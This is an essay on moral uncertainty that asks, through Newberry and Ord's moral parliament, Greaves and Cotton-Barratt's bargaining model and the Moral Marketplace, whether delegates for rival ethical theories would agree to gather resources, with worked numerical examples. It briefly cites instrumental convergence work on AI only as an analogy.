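# Would a moral parliament agree to gather resources? Bargaining between ethical theories and acquisition as a compromise

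## What is a moral parliament, and what would it mean for one to agree on gathering resources?

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly that philosophers use to think about what a person should do when she does not know which ethical theory is true. Each theory she takes seriously has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, and in some versions also vote, and she does whatever they settle on.

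One of the many agreements a moral parliament could reach is to hold off spending on any theory's aims and build up money, influence and other general-purpose means that every delegate could use later. This looks attractive because it seems to require so little of anyone. Whether delegates would tend to choose it is less obvious than it sounds, and stating the question properly takes some groundwork.

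### Doubt about ethics

People often know the facts and still don't know what they ought to do. A shopper may have read everything about how farmers raise pigs and still be unsure whether eating pork is wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use the term moral uncertainty for this kind of doubt, which is about moral rather than descriptive matters. Catholic theologians argued over the problem in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but modern philosophers took it up late. *Moral Uncertainty* counts only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treat it at length.

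An everyday case comes from Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Kira is choosing dinner. She can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and she would enjoy them in that order. She takes four moral views seriously:

- Human Welfare, on which only the welfare of humans counts (40%).
- Vertebrate Welfare, on which pigs count too but clams do not (30%).
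- Animal Welfare, on which pigs and clams both count (10%).
- No Pork, on which eating pork is never permissible (20%).

The percentages are Kira's credences, the probabilities she assigns to each theory being true. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a given theory favours it. Some theories allow choiceworthiness to be expressed in numbers, while others only rank the options, and a few leave some pairs unranked. Even where there are numbers, the zero point and the size of the unit may be arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit, which makes it hard to add choiceworthiness across theories.

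Not everyone agrees that there is a problem to solve. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson have defended the view that Kira ought to do what the true theory requires, whatever her doubts. In her lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that this gives too little guidance, because Kira cannot follow the true theory on purpose if she does not know which one it is. Philosophers writing about moral parliaments take Greaves's side for granted and ask what it is appropriate for Kira to do given her credences.

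### The two standard rules

The simplest answer is to follow the theory you find most likely, a rule philosophers call "my favourite theory". Kira's favourite is Human Welfare, so she orders the pork pie, even though she is 60% confident that eating it is wrong.

Newberry and Ord make a sharper objection, that the rule's advice depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten slightly different versions. Each version gets 9%, so egoism is her favourite theory, and following the rule may require her to do something she is 90% sure is wrong. The rule also ignores stakes. If a theory with 51% credence slightly favours an option, the rule recommends that option even if it would be catastrophic according to a theory with 49% credence.

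Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) repairs both faults. It carries over the standard treatment of factual uncertainty, in which one weighs how good each outcome would be by how probable it is. For an option A and theories 1 to n,

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

where pᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. The agent chooses an option for which this sum is highest. MacAskill and his co-authors defend a form of MEC as the default account, with departures for cases in which the sum is not well defined.

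Newberry and Ord give no numbers for Kira's dinner, so the ones below are invented for illustration. They are consistent with the published verdicts about which dishes each view permits.

| View (credence) | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare (40%) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | −40 | 8 | 6 |
| Animal Welfare (10%) | −40 | −40 | 6 |
| No Pork (20%) | −100 | 0 | 0 |
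| Expected choiceworthiness | −32 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

MEC picks the curry, as Newberry and Ord think it plausibly would. But if Animal Welfare put the linguine at −5 instead of −40, the linguine would rise to 5.1 and win. The choice of Kira's dinner therefore depends on how the suffering of clams on one theory compares with the pleasure of a meal on another, and there is no widely accepted method for making such comparisons.

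A related worry is called fanaticism. Imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone with very little credence in that theory might still find that it dominates her sum, because the numbers in its row are so large. The parliament's inventors wanted a rule that would take stakes into account without letting a theory gain influence this way.

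### Where the parliament came from

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006, according to Newberry and Ord, and developed it with Toby Ord, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009) is the first public sketch of the idea. In it, he calls the parliament a kind of metaphor that is probably not exactly correct and is "a bit under-determined", but that seems to get things roughly right.

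He illustrates the benefit he hoped for with someone who has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness. Each theory's influence in her parliament depends on her credence in it, so she would mostly act selfishly. But the utilitarian delegates can give way on the many issues that matter little to them in return for getting their way on the few that matter a great deal. She might therefore donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live entirely for herself.

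Under Bostrom's voting rule, the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its share of the votes, but the parliament in fact always takes the option with the most votes. The rule is meant to keep a bare majority from having all the power. Bostrom left open how the delegates bargain beforehand. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, invited readers to work out a formal version together. (Outside philosophy, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses an automated parliament as an objective for AI agents.) Two more careful treatments then developed Bostrom's sketch in different ways.

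In Newberry and Ord's report, the delegates still vote. Newberry and Ord treat the moral parliament as a family of rules, one for each voting procedure, and tentatively favour Bostrom's procedure, which they call proportional chances voting. It gives even a small minority something to bargain with. Before the vote, delegates may trade support across issues. They may also propose new options, which matters for any argument about gathering resources, because waiting and building up means first is the sort of option a delegate might add.

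For Kira they imagine a hundred delegates: 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. They judge that the parliament would most plausibly choose lentil curry, because nobody objects strongly to it. They admit that the case has too little structure for a formal verdict, and their informal one seems shakier than they suggest. The linguine with clams is the first choice of Vertebrate Welfare and the second choice of Human Welfare, and No Pork permits it, so only the ten Animal Welfare delegates could not accept it. Those ten might have enough to offer the others in return for giving it up, depending on the rules and on whether the parliament is making other decisions at the same time.

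The other treatment replaces voting with the economic theory of bargaining. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019; published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think voting is a poor fit for theories that specify how much better one option is than another. Bargaining theory can use that information, while the voting methods philosophers had explored for moral uncertainty used only rankings. In their model, each theory is a player with its own choiceworthiness function, its weight is the agent's credence in it, and a formula called the Nash bargaining solution determines the deal they reach.

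### What counts as a deal worth making

The bargaining version needs two further notions, and the claim about resources needs them too.

A Pareto improvement is a change that is worse for no delegate and better for at least one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have an example that shows both how useful the notion is and how soon it gives out. Abdullah hands out grants. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans, and has four applications in front of him, with these scores:

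| Proposal | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Moving from the rat study to any of the other three options is a Pareto improvement, so the delegates can rule it out. This is true even of the leaflets, since the humans-only delegate gets 0 either way and the all-species delegate gains 70. Among the remaining three, every move that helps one delegate hurts the other, so looking for Pareto improvements can't settle which one to choose.

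The other notion is the disagreement point, the outcome that is assumed to follow if the delegates reach no deal. No delegate will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than at the disagreement point, so this point determines which deals are possible. It also affects how well each delegate does in the bargain, since a delegate who would lose little from a breakdown can hold out for more.

Moral theories, unlike a union and an employer, have no actual outcome that follows if their talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, and that the theorist has to choose a disagreement point, the outcome assumed if talks fail, that makes the resulting rule a good one. They list several candidates. One gives every delegate the worst score it could get from any available option. Another, which they call the random dictator point, is a lottery in which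 each theory gets its favourite option with probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. A third is fixed from outside, for instance as the agent doing nothing.

Almost any deal is better than everyone's worst outcome, but fewer are better than a one-in-ten chance of getting exactly what you want. A delegate who cares about one urgent thing may well prefer that chance to a deal.

### Why anyone would expect agreement on resources

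The reason to expect delegates to converge on resources comes from separate work, mostly about artificial agents. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Under this thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for nearly any final goal.

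The standard example is an agent that wants only to fill the world with paperclips. It values money and energy only because they help it make more paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the usual candidates for such shared means, including resources, information and keeping one's options open, and suggests that pursuing many or all of them counts as seeking power.

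The same idea has an everyday version in human ethics. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what makes the future good, observes that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Someone who thinks wellbeing is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what one wants will both want good health, though neither values it for its own sake. But the essay warns that this kind of agreement will probably break down once people have as much of these useful things as they need and turn to what they ultimately want. A life optimized for pleasure may then contain little that the second person values.

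The same caution applies to delegates. If they agree to gather resources only because resources are useful, they still haven't agreed on how to spend them.

A second gap between the two literatures concerns whether the gathered resources must be shared. Instrumental convergence is mostly a claim about what an observer can predict. The article *Instrumental convergence* argues that we may not know whether an agent wants paperclips or diamonds, but can still guess with some confidence that it will try to obtain more matter, energy and computation. Whichever goal the agent has, it keeps what it gathers and uses it for that goal. A morally uncertain person, by contrast, has one set of resources and several theories about how to use it. Even if each theory would favour gathering resources when it alone determines their use, it may not favour gathering resources that it has to share with the others.

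### The claim

This report examines the claim that delegates in a moral parliament tend to agree on gathering resources, which means increasing the agent's money, influence or other general-purpose means instead of spending them now on a theory's aims. No published text appears to state this claim outright. It combines ideas from work on moral parliaments and work on instrumental convergence.

1. Gathering resources is better for every delegate than no deal. That is, each delegate prefers it to the disagreement point.
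2. The delegates would choose gathering resources over the other deals open to them.

The first part requires every delegate to gain, which is stronger than a Pareto improvement, where some delegates may gain nothing. The stronger requirement is there because a delegate who gains nothing has no reason to bargain for the deal. The second part does not follow from the first. In Abdullah's case, three proposals beat the rat study, so he can't conclude that he should fund cash transfers just because they are one of the three.

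A case from MacAskill and his co-authors shows the difference between the two parts of the claim. Alice has £20. She could spend it on a pleasant meal out, or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows these facts but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. The figures from here on are invented. Suppose she has equal credence in a theory that favours the nets and a theory that favours the meal, and each theory's delegate counts only the pounds that go to its own side. If the delegates toss a coin for the £20 when they fail to agree, each can expect £10. Suppose Alice could instead invest the money, have £30 later, and divide it equally. Each delegate would then get £15 instead of £10, so the first part of the claim holds.

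But suppose there is a generously sponsored charity dinner this week, where the same £20 buys a meal and some nets that are together worth £17 to each delegate. Investing still beats the coin toss but not the dinner, so the second part fails. Or suppose there is no dinner and the malaria season starts on Monday, so nets bought later would do much less good. The delegate for the nets may then prefer an even chance of £20 today to a certain £15 next year, in which case the first part fails too.

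A moral parliament can also agree on something other than gathering resources. In Bostrom's original example, an egoist with a utilitarian streak gives away part of her income and spends the rest on herself. Her parliament compromises by dividing the money rather than letting it grow.

It also matters how much the parliament decides in one session. Newberry and Ord discuss sessions that cover a single dinner, dinners in general, or every choice in a person's life. Broader sessions leave more room for compromise but make it harder to work out what the delegates would say. Newberry and Ord recommend following common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. Under that arrangement, the parliament might decide to gather resources without deciding how to use them. Alice's delegates can vote today to invest the £20, but unless today's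 session also covers the spending, another session will have to decide what the £30 is for, and by then Alice may have changed her mind about how likely each theory is.

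## When is gathering resources better for every theory?

Each of Alice's delegates may want more money for itself but still not want Alice to have more, because its rivals will spend some of it, perhaps on things the delegate doesn't care about or on undoing its work. Similarly, a political party would like a bigger campaign fund, but it would not welcome a donor doubling both its own fund and its opponent's.

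### Giving each delegate its own money

Whether a shared pot helps a delegate depends on how much of it the delegate will direct, so a useful model has to specify that amount. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose such a model, the Moral Marketplace, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Instead of seats and votes, each delegate has a share of the agent's budget equal to the agent's credence in the delegate's theory, and may spend that share in any way open to the agent. Delegates can also sign contracts with one another, but they do so only if each does better under the contract than by spending its share independently.

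In Torn Up, the case that motivates the model, Jane plans to give away her fortune. One theory she takes seriously favours deworming pills for children in distant countries, and another favours the soup kitchens in her home town. Neither theory's delegate has anything to offer the other, so they make no bargain. Each spends its own share of the fortune, which is set by Jane's credence in the theory it represents. Kaczmarek and colleagues suspect that many people would find this the natural answer, and they point out that some very large donors already seem to do something similar.

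The disagreement point in the Marketplace is therefore each delegate spending its own share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did not consider this option. Their random dictator point instead uses a lottery to give one theory control of the whole decision. In *Moral Trade*, an article about bargains between people with different ethical views, Ord (2015) remarks in a footnote that moral uncertainty has no counterpart to the default that two people fall back on when they decline to trade. The Marketplace supplies a default by analogy with property, since owners may use what they own without asking others. One can doubt the analogy, because theories don't own anything in the ordinary sense, but it is useful for a question about resources because it puts a number on each delegate's stake.

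### Growth, delay and shares

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an earlier sketch of the same approach, describes a donor with 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a view on which morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people. In Plant's example, the priority is reducing risks to human survival, such as those from unsafe artificial intelligence, according to total utilitarianism, and global poverty according to the other view. Money spent on either cause hardly affects the other, so the two theories' delegates split the money.

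Suppose the donor has a budget of 100, which will grow to 140 in a year if she gathers resources instead of spending (these figures are invented). The survival delegate owns 60 today and the poverty delegate owns 40. If the proportions stay the same, they will have 84 and 56 next year, and both gain if neither minds waiting. This is true even though each thinks the other will spend its share on something second-rate, because neither is paying for the other's plans.

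In general, a delegate gains from gathering if

growth × discount × later share > share now

Growth is the factor by which the whole budget increases, here 1.4. The discount is how much a pound spent on the delegate's aims next year is worth to it, compared with a pound spent today. It is 1 for a delegate who doesn't mind waiting. For the poverty delegate the left side comes to 1.4 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.56, which is more than the 0.40 on the right. The delegate could see its share fall to 29% and still come out slightly ahead, which gives it some protection if the donor's credences shift in the meantime. (The condition also assumes that twice the money does a delegate's cause twice as much good. That is reasonable for one person's donations to a large cause, but not for every theory.)

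Some aims suffer more from delay than others. Suppose the poverty delegate thinks that feeding a child next year does little to make up for hunger this year, and so values a pound next year at only 60p today. The 56 it would have next year is then worth 56 × 0.6 = 33.6, less than the 40 it already has, so it refuses to wait. If its share stays constant, it will refuse whenever it values a pound next year at less than 1/1.4 of a pound today, or about 71p.

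In the Marketplace, this refusal does not stop the other delegate from investing. The poverty delegate spends its 40 today, and the survival delegate invests its 60, which grows to 84, exactly what it would have had if both had waited. The survival delegate would therefore have gained nothing by persuading the poverty delegate to wait. If both want to wait, each can invest its own money without consulting the other. When growth is proportional to the sum invested, delegates who own their shares can all gather resources without *agreeing* to do so, and they have nothing to bargain over.

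A real agreement becomes necessary when gathering only works on a large scale. Suppose the investment has a minimum of 100. The survival delegate can't get in alone, so if talks fail it has only its 60. The poverty delegate, with its discount of 0.6, needs more than 40/0.6, or about 67, next year to make waiting worthwhile. The two requirements add up to about 127, and there will be 140. The delegates can therefore settle on 72 for survival and 68 for poverty, and both gain, although the poverty delegate began with only 40% of the money. With suitable later shares, pooling the budget can beat spending now for every delegate whenever

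s₁/d₁ + s₂/d₂ + … + sₙ/dₙ < g

where sᵢ is a delegate's present share, dᵢ is its discount and g is the growth factor. Here the sum is 0.60/1 + 0.40/0.6, or about 1.27, and g is 1.4.

Many of the resources people gather are like the investment with a minimum. Someone who does 60% of a medical degree does not get 60% of a doctor's income or influence. Ord gives an everyday example of the remedy of giving the reluctant party more. Two people usually spend Sunday afternoon on separate good causes and would achieve much more by working together on one of them, but each values the other's cause slightly too little to join it. Both can gain if the person whose cause they choose redirects some charitable donations to the other's favourite charity.

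Differences in patience can also produce a trade that reduces gathering. Forethought lists differing time preferences among the reasons why groups with different values might keep trading even in a technologically mature society. Suppose investment again has no minimum, and the donor expects another 100 next year, of which the poverty delegate will own 40. That 40 is worth 24 to the poverty delegate today, so the survival delegate can offer it 26 now in exchange. Both gain, because the poverty delegate gets 2 more than its share was worth to it, and the survival delegate gets 40 next year for money that would otherwise have grown to 36.4. The donor now invests 34 this year instead of 60.

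### When delegates work against each other

Ord describes two colleagues who, unlike the survival and poverty delegates, can't ignore each other's spending. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun-control charity, each to influence the same bill. An onlooker points out that their gifts will cancel out and that they both think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send Oxfam the whole $2,000. Ord calls this moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

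Kaczmarek and colleagues put a similar conflict inside one person. In their Procreation case, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is gravely wrong to create people even if they would be happy. She can give her savings to a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative, or the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. Write f, c and m for the fractions of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and nets. The choiceworthiness of her giving is then

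- 10f − 10c + 3m according to total utilitarianism
- −10f + 10c + 3m according to anti-natalism

If each delegate spends its half on its favourite, f and c are both 0.5 and both scores are 0, no better than if Jane had thrown the money away. Yet neither delegate can raise its own score by changing its spending alone. Whatever the anti-natalist delegate does, a pound spent on fertility adds more than three times as much to the utilitarian score as a pound spent on nets, and the anti-natalist delegate is in the same position with contraception. Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma, in which each party does what is best by its own standards but together they produce an outcome that is worse by the standards of both.

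A contract gets them out. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains over the disagreement point, and since both scores are 0 there, this is just the product of the scores. If x stands for f − c, the product is

(3m + 10x)(3m − 10x) = 9m² − 100x²

which is largest when all the money goes to nets (m = 1, x = 0). Each delegate then scores 3.

Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that each initiative's impact is proportional to what Jane gives it, because her wealth is small next to what the world already spends on such initiatives. We can extend their case by supposing that Jane could double her fortune before giving it away, and that impact would still be proportional to what she gives.

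| | Total utilitarian delegate | Anti-natalist delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Original fortune, each funds its favourite | 0 | 0 |
| Original fortune, all to nets | 3 | 3 |
| Doubled fortune, each funds its favourite | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled fortune, all to nets | 6 | 6 |

More resources help these two delegates only if they also agree on how to spend them. If they spend against each other, even multiplying the fortune by a hundred gains neither of them anything. If they agree on nets, doubling the fortune takes each of them from 3 to 6.

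This makes gathering rather unlike moral trade. Ord's definition of moral trade excludes a deal in which the directors of two charities exchange a car for a website redesign, because that deal depends on a difference in their needs rather than in their moral views. A pact to pool and invest money is closer to the directors' exchange, since two delegates with exactly the same theory would have as much reason to sign it. The moral disagreement returns when the delegates have to decide how to spend the larger sum.

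Growth can even be harmful by a theory's own standards. If the proportions of spending stay fixed, doubling Jane's fortune doubles every score, which is bad for any delegate whose score is negative. This problem doesn't show up when her credences are equal, but suppose she has 70% credence in total utilitarianism. With no contract, 70% of her money goes to fertility and 30% to contraception, and the scores are 4 and −4. Sending everything to nets would give each delegate 3, so the utilitarian delegate refuses because it already gets 4. It would accept if its share were below 65%.

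Plant notices this obstacle. He writes that a delegate with £1,000 facing a delegate with £1 might rather put all its money into its own cause and let the other slightly counteract it. He concludes that the two would then split the money. That seems too quick, because they can still make a small deal. Ord considers a case where Christopher had planned to give $10,000 to gun control. He and Rebecca could each agree to redirect $1,000, and he would give the other $9,000 as before. Jane's delegates can do the same. If each moves 30% of the fortune to nets, 40% is left for fertility and both scores rise, to 5.8 and −2.2.

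But if the fortune doubles and the deal stays the same, the scores are 11.6 and −4.4. The anti-natalist delegate is now worse off than it would have been with no growth and no deal, so it has reason to oppose gathering unless it also gets better terms. If a quarter of the doubled fortune goes to fertility and the rest to nets, the scores are 9.5 and −0.5, which is better for both delegates than anything they could get by swapping today. However, the utilitarian delegate would get 9.5 instead of the 11.6 it might have hoped for, and in the Marketplace it can double its own share without anyone's permission. The anti-natalist delegate would be in a much stronger position if it could block the whole plan.

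### When a delegate needs only so much

All these calculations assume that a delegate can always use more resources. That isn't true, or isn't obviously true, of many ethical views. Bostrom calls values "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them more or less completely. The view that we should make sure everyone now alive has a decent life may well be satiable, but total utilitarianism is not, because it counts twice as many equally happy people as twice as good.

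Diminishing returns weaken the case for waiting even before any limit is reached. Suppose the good a delegate can do rises with the square root of its money, perhaps because it funds the cheapest opportunities first. Growth of 40% then brings only about 18% more good, since √1.4 is about 1.18. A delegate with a discount factor of 0.8 would gain from waiting if returns were constant (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12), but it loses with square-root returns (√1.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.95).

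Yet limited demands also make abundance useful for compromise. In the earlier example, the budget is 100 and the delegates have shares of 60 and 40. If each delegate wants 70 and has no use for more, today's budget cannot satisfy both, but next year's budget of 140 will be exactly enough. The delegate with the larger share will own 84 and can give the 14 it has no use for to the other, which will then have 70 too. If the budget had grown to 1,400, satisfying a delegate that wants 70 would take only 5% of it.

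Forethought's essay gives an example on a much larger scale. Suppose most people in the far future hold common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the society they want and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority. Each group would think the result is close to the best possible. The essay recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to the views that are easiest to satisfy, since this would take so little away from everyone else.

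However, a delegate that already has enough gains nothing from further growth. If the smaller delegate wants only 20, its share of 40 already exceeds that, and a share of 56 next year would be no better. It has no reason to oppose gathering or to bargain for it, so gathering is not better for *every* delegate.

Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an indifferent delegate in a case they call Nets or Wheels. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car, but the same money could save a child from malaria. He is fairly confident of a common-sense view on which giving the money away is admirable but optional, and has some sympathy for Peter Singer's view that he is obliged to give it. They imagine the Singer delegate begging the common-sense delegate to give its share as well. But the Singer delegate has nothing to offer in return, and the common-sense delegate would be equally happy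 with the car. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that either choice is then appropriate for George. If we apply the same rule to gathering, an agent may invest a satisfied delegate's surplus but need not, so the rule gives us no reason to expect gathering.

The indifference also disappears if there is any chance that the money will be gone next year, because a delegate who wants 20 would then rather spend 20 today. The remaining 80 can still grow to 112 for whoever can use it. So a delegate with limited aims will tend to want them met at once, and won't mind what happens to the rest of the money.

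How much such a delegate wants a deal also depends on what happens without one. In the Marketplace it owns 40 and is already content. Under the random dictator point it has a 40% chance of controlling the whole budget and a 60% chance of getting nothing, which is worth only 0.4 × 20 = 8 to it. A plan to gather and then divide the 140 would guarantee it the full 20. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, makes the general point that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. In this example, though, the gain comes from the guarantee, not the growth, because dividing the original 100 today would also give the delegate its 20.

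Delegates with unlimited demands are in nearly the opposite position. Forethought is pessimistic about trade between people who care as much about the far future as about the present and value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Each side's best use of a galaxy is probably so specific that no compromise would be much better, by both sides' standards, than letting each keep its own galaxies. There may be exceptions. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members have plenty of both. Similarity between two views doesn't help. Annie and Bob both value worship, but of different deities, and there is no way to worship both at once. Either would probably gain more from trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

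Unlimited demands for unrelated causes are close to ideal for gathering resources, even though they leave the delegates with almost nothing to bargain about. The survival and poverty delegates had nothing to trade, but when neither minded waiting, both benefited from the growth to 140. The exception is a demand to have more than someone else. Forethought mentions people who might want more galactic-scale art installations than their rivals have. A delegate who cares only about the ratio of its resources to the others' gains nothing from growth that turns 60 against 40 into 84 against 56, which leaves that ratio unchanged.

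It is hard to tell in advance which theories have limited demands. Forethought gives some weight, but not much, to the argument that people who become enormously rich will run out of selfish uses for their money and turn to altruistic ones. A person can want ever more years of bliss, or ever more shrines to herself. Today's billionaires also give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is evidence about people rather than ethical theories, but egoism is one of the theories that might send a delegate, and a demand that looks modest at today's budgets may have no limit.

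That possibility affects when the delegates should bargain. Forethought points out that the same bargaining procedure can give very different results before and after everyone becomes rich. For example, a delegate might want above all that everyone now living should be safe and well, and beyond that have a mild but unlimited desire for more of everything. While resources are scarce, the other delegates can meet its urgent demand in exchange for most of what remains. If they all gather first and bargain afterwards, the delegate can easily meet that demand from its own share. That leaves only its unlimited desire to bargain over, which no small concession will satisfy. The other delegates therefore have a reason to agree on how resources will be spent before the gathering begins.

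## Would bargaining delegates choose gathering over other compromises?

Even if every delegate would gain from gathering resources, they may prefer other deals, and they can gather on many different terms. After pooling their budget, the survival and poverty delegates could settle on 72 and 68, but both would also gain from 65 and 75. To say what they would choose, we need a rule that picks one deal out of a range.

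### The Nash bargaining solution

The usual rule comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In his example, Bill and Jack have no money but own a few things they could swap. Each puts a number on how much he wants each item. For every possible swap, we work out how much each man gains compared with keeping what he has, and multiply the two gains. The Nash bargaining solution is the swap with the highest product.

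In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. Jack gets the ball because adding one to the smaller of two gains raises their product more than adding one to the larger.

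Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply an asymmetric version of the rule to moral theories. The delegates choose the deal x for which this product is highest:

(CW₁(x) − CW₁(d))^p₁ × (CW₂(x) − CW₂(d))^p₂ × … × (CWₙ(x) − CWₙ(d))^pₙ

Here d is the disagreement point, and each bracket is one delegate's gain over it. We discard any deal that leaves some delegate with a loss. For each remaining deal, we raise each delegate's gain to the power of the agent's credence in that delegate's theory, then multiply the results together.

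The exponents give more influence to theories with higher credence. If two delegates divide a sum of money, start from nothing and value every pound equally, each gets a fraction equal to the credence in its theory. The exponents also solve the counting problem with "my favourite theory". Since xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ, ten identical copies of utilitarianism with 9% credence each have as much influence together as a single copy with 90%.

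Nash didn't simply propose the product. He showed that, for two people, no other rule meets four requirements:

- The deal must not be one that both people could improve on.
- If the two people's positions are mirror images of each other, they must gain equally.
- The deal must not depend on the zero point or the unit of either person's numbers. (Nash builds this into his account of utility instead of listing it with the others.)
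- If we remove some of the options they did not choose, and nothing else changes, they must choose the same deal as before.

His proof starts by setting the disagreement point at zero for both people and rescaling their numbers so that the deal with the highest product scores (1, 1). No other available deal can have scores that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a higher product than (1, 1) alone. So all the available deals fit inside a larger, symmetrical set of deals whose scores add up to at most 2. In that larger set, the first two requirements force the choice of (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also available in the smaller set, the fourth requirement makes it the choice there too.

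The asymmetric version drops the second requirement, because theories with different credences are not in symmetric positions. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that one can replace the first requirement with individual rationality, which concerns how each person does compared with no deal, and get the same result. The solution also has support apart from the axioms. Greaves notes that various sensible-looking procedures for making offers and counter-offers lead to it.

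The third requirement matters most for moral theories. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies every product by the same number, 1,000 to the power of the credence in that theory, so the ranking of the deals doesn't change. Adding a constant to all the theory's scores doesn't change the ranking either, because the constant cancels out when we subtract the disagreement point. Larger numbers therefore don't give a theory more influence, and nobody has to make the comparison between theories that decided Kira's dinner under MEC.

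A drawback of this approach is that the stakes sometimes don't affect the result. Greaves considers someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than not eating it, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, the solution is to eat meat with 90% probability, however serious the possible wrong. Stakes make no difference whenever there are only two options and the theories rank them in opposite ways. They begin to matter when there is a third option that both theories rate fairly highly.

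### Gathering as a shared second choice

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options. One scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and the third, a compromise, scores 0.7 on both. They do not say what the options are, but we can turn them into a choice about resources.

A donor has 100 to spend. Spending it all on the first theory's cause scores 1 for that theory's delegate and 0 for the second theory's delegate, or (1, 0). Spending it all on the second theory's cause scores (0, 1). If she gathers resources instead, she will have 140 next year, and a rule she cannot change will send half to each cause. Each cause then gets 70, so if neither delegate minds waiting, the scores are (0.7, 0.7), and both delegates rank gathering second, behind spending everything on their own cause.

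Take the disagreement point to be each delegate's worst outcome, which is 0 for both. The delegates may mix the options, so suppose the donor gathers a fraction t of her budget and spends the rest on the first cause now. The first delegate scores 1 − 0.3t and the second scores 0.7t. If p is her credence in the first theory, the delegates maximize

(1 − 0.3t)^p × (0.7t)^(1 − p)

The product is highest when t = (1 − p)/0.3. At a credence of 0.7, t = 1, so the donor gathers everything. At lower credences the formula gives a value above 1, which is impossible, so she still gathers everything. The same calculation with the causes swapped gives a lower limit of 0.3. The donor therefore gathers everything when her credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, the same range that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report for their unnamed third option.

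At a credence of 0.8, t is two-thirds. The donor spends 33 on the first cause now and invests 67, which grows to 93 and gives each cause 47. The first cause gets 80 and the second gets 47. If she had split her 100 in proportion to her credences, they would have received 80 and 20, so all the benefit of the growth goes to the less likely theory.

The range of credences for which gathering wins outright depends on how much the budget grows. If it grows by a factor of g and the causes share it equally, the range is 1 − g/2 to g/2. With 10% growth, that is 45% to 55%. If the budget doubles, each cause's half is as large as the whole present budget, so gathering wins whatever the credences are.

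A mixture of one-third spending and two-thirds gathering could mean that the donor divides her budget, or that she rolls a die, spending the whole budget if it lands on one or two and putting it all toward gathering otherwise. Under the Nash solution, the two are equally good because they have the same expected scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this dubious because they doubt that people who want to split their donations between two charities would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give everything to one of them.

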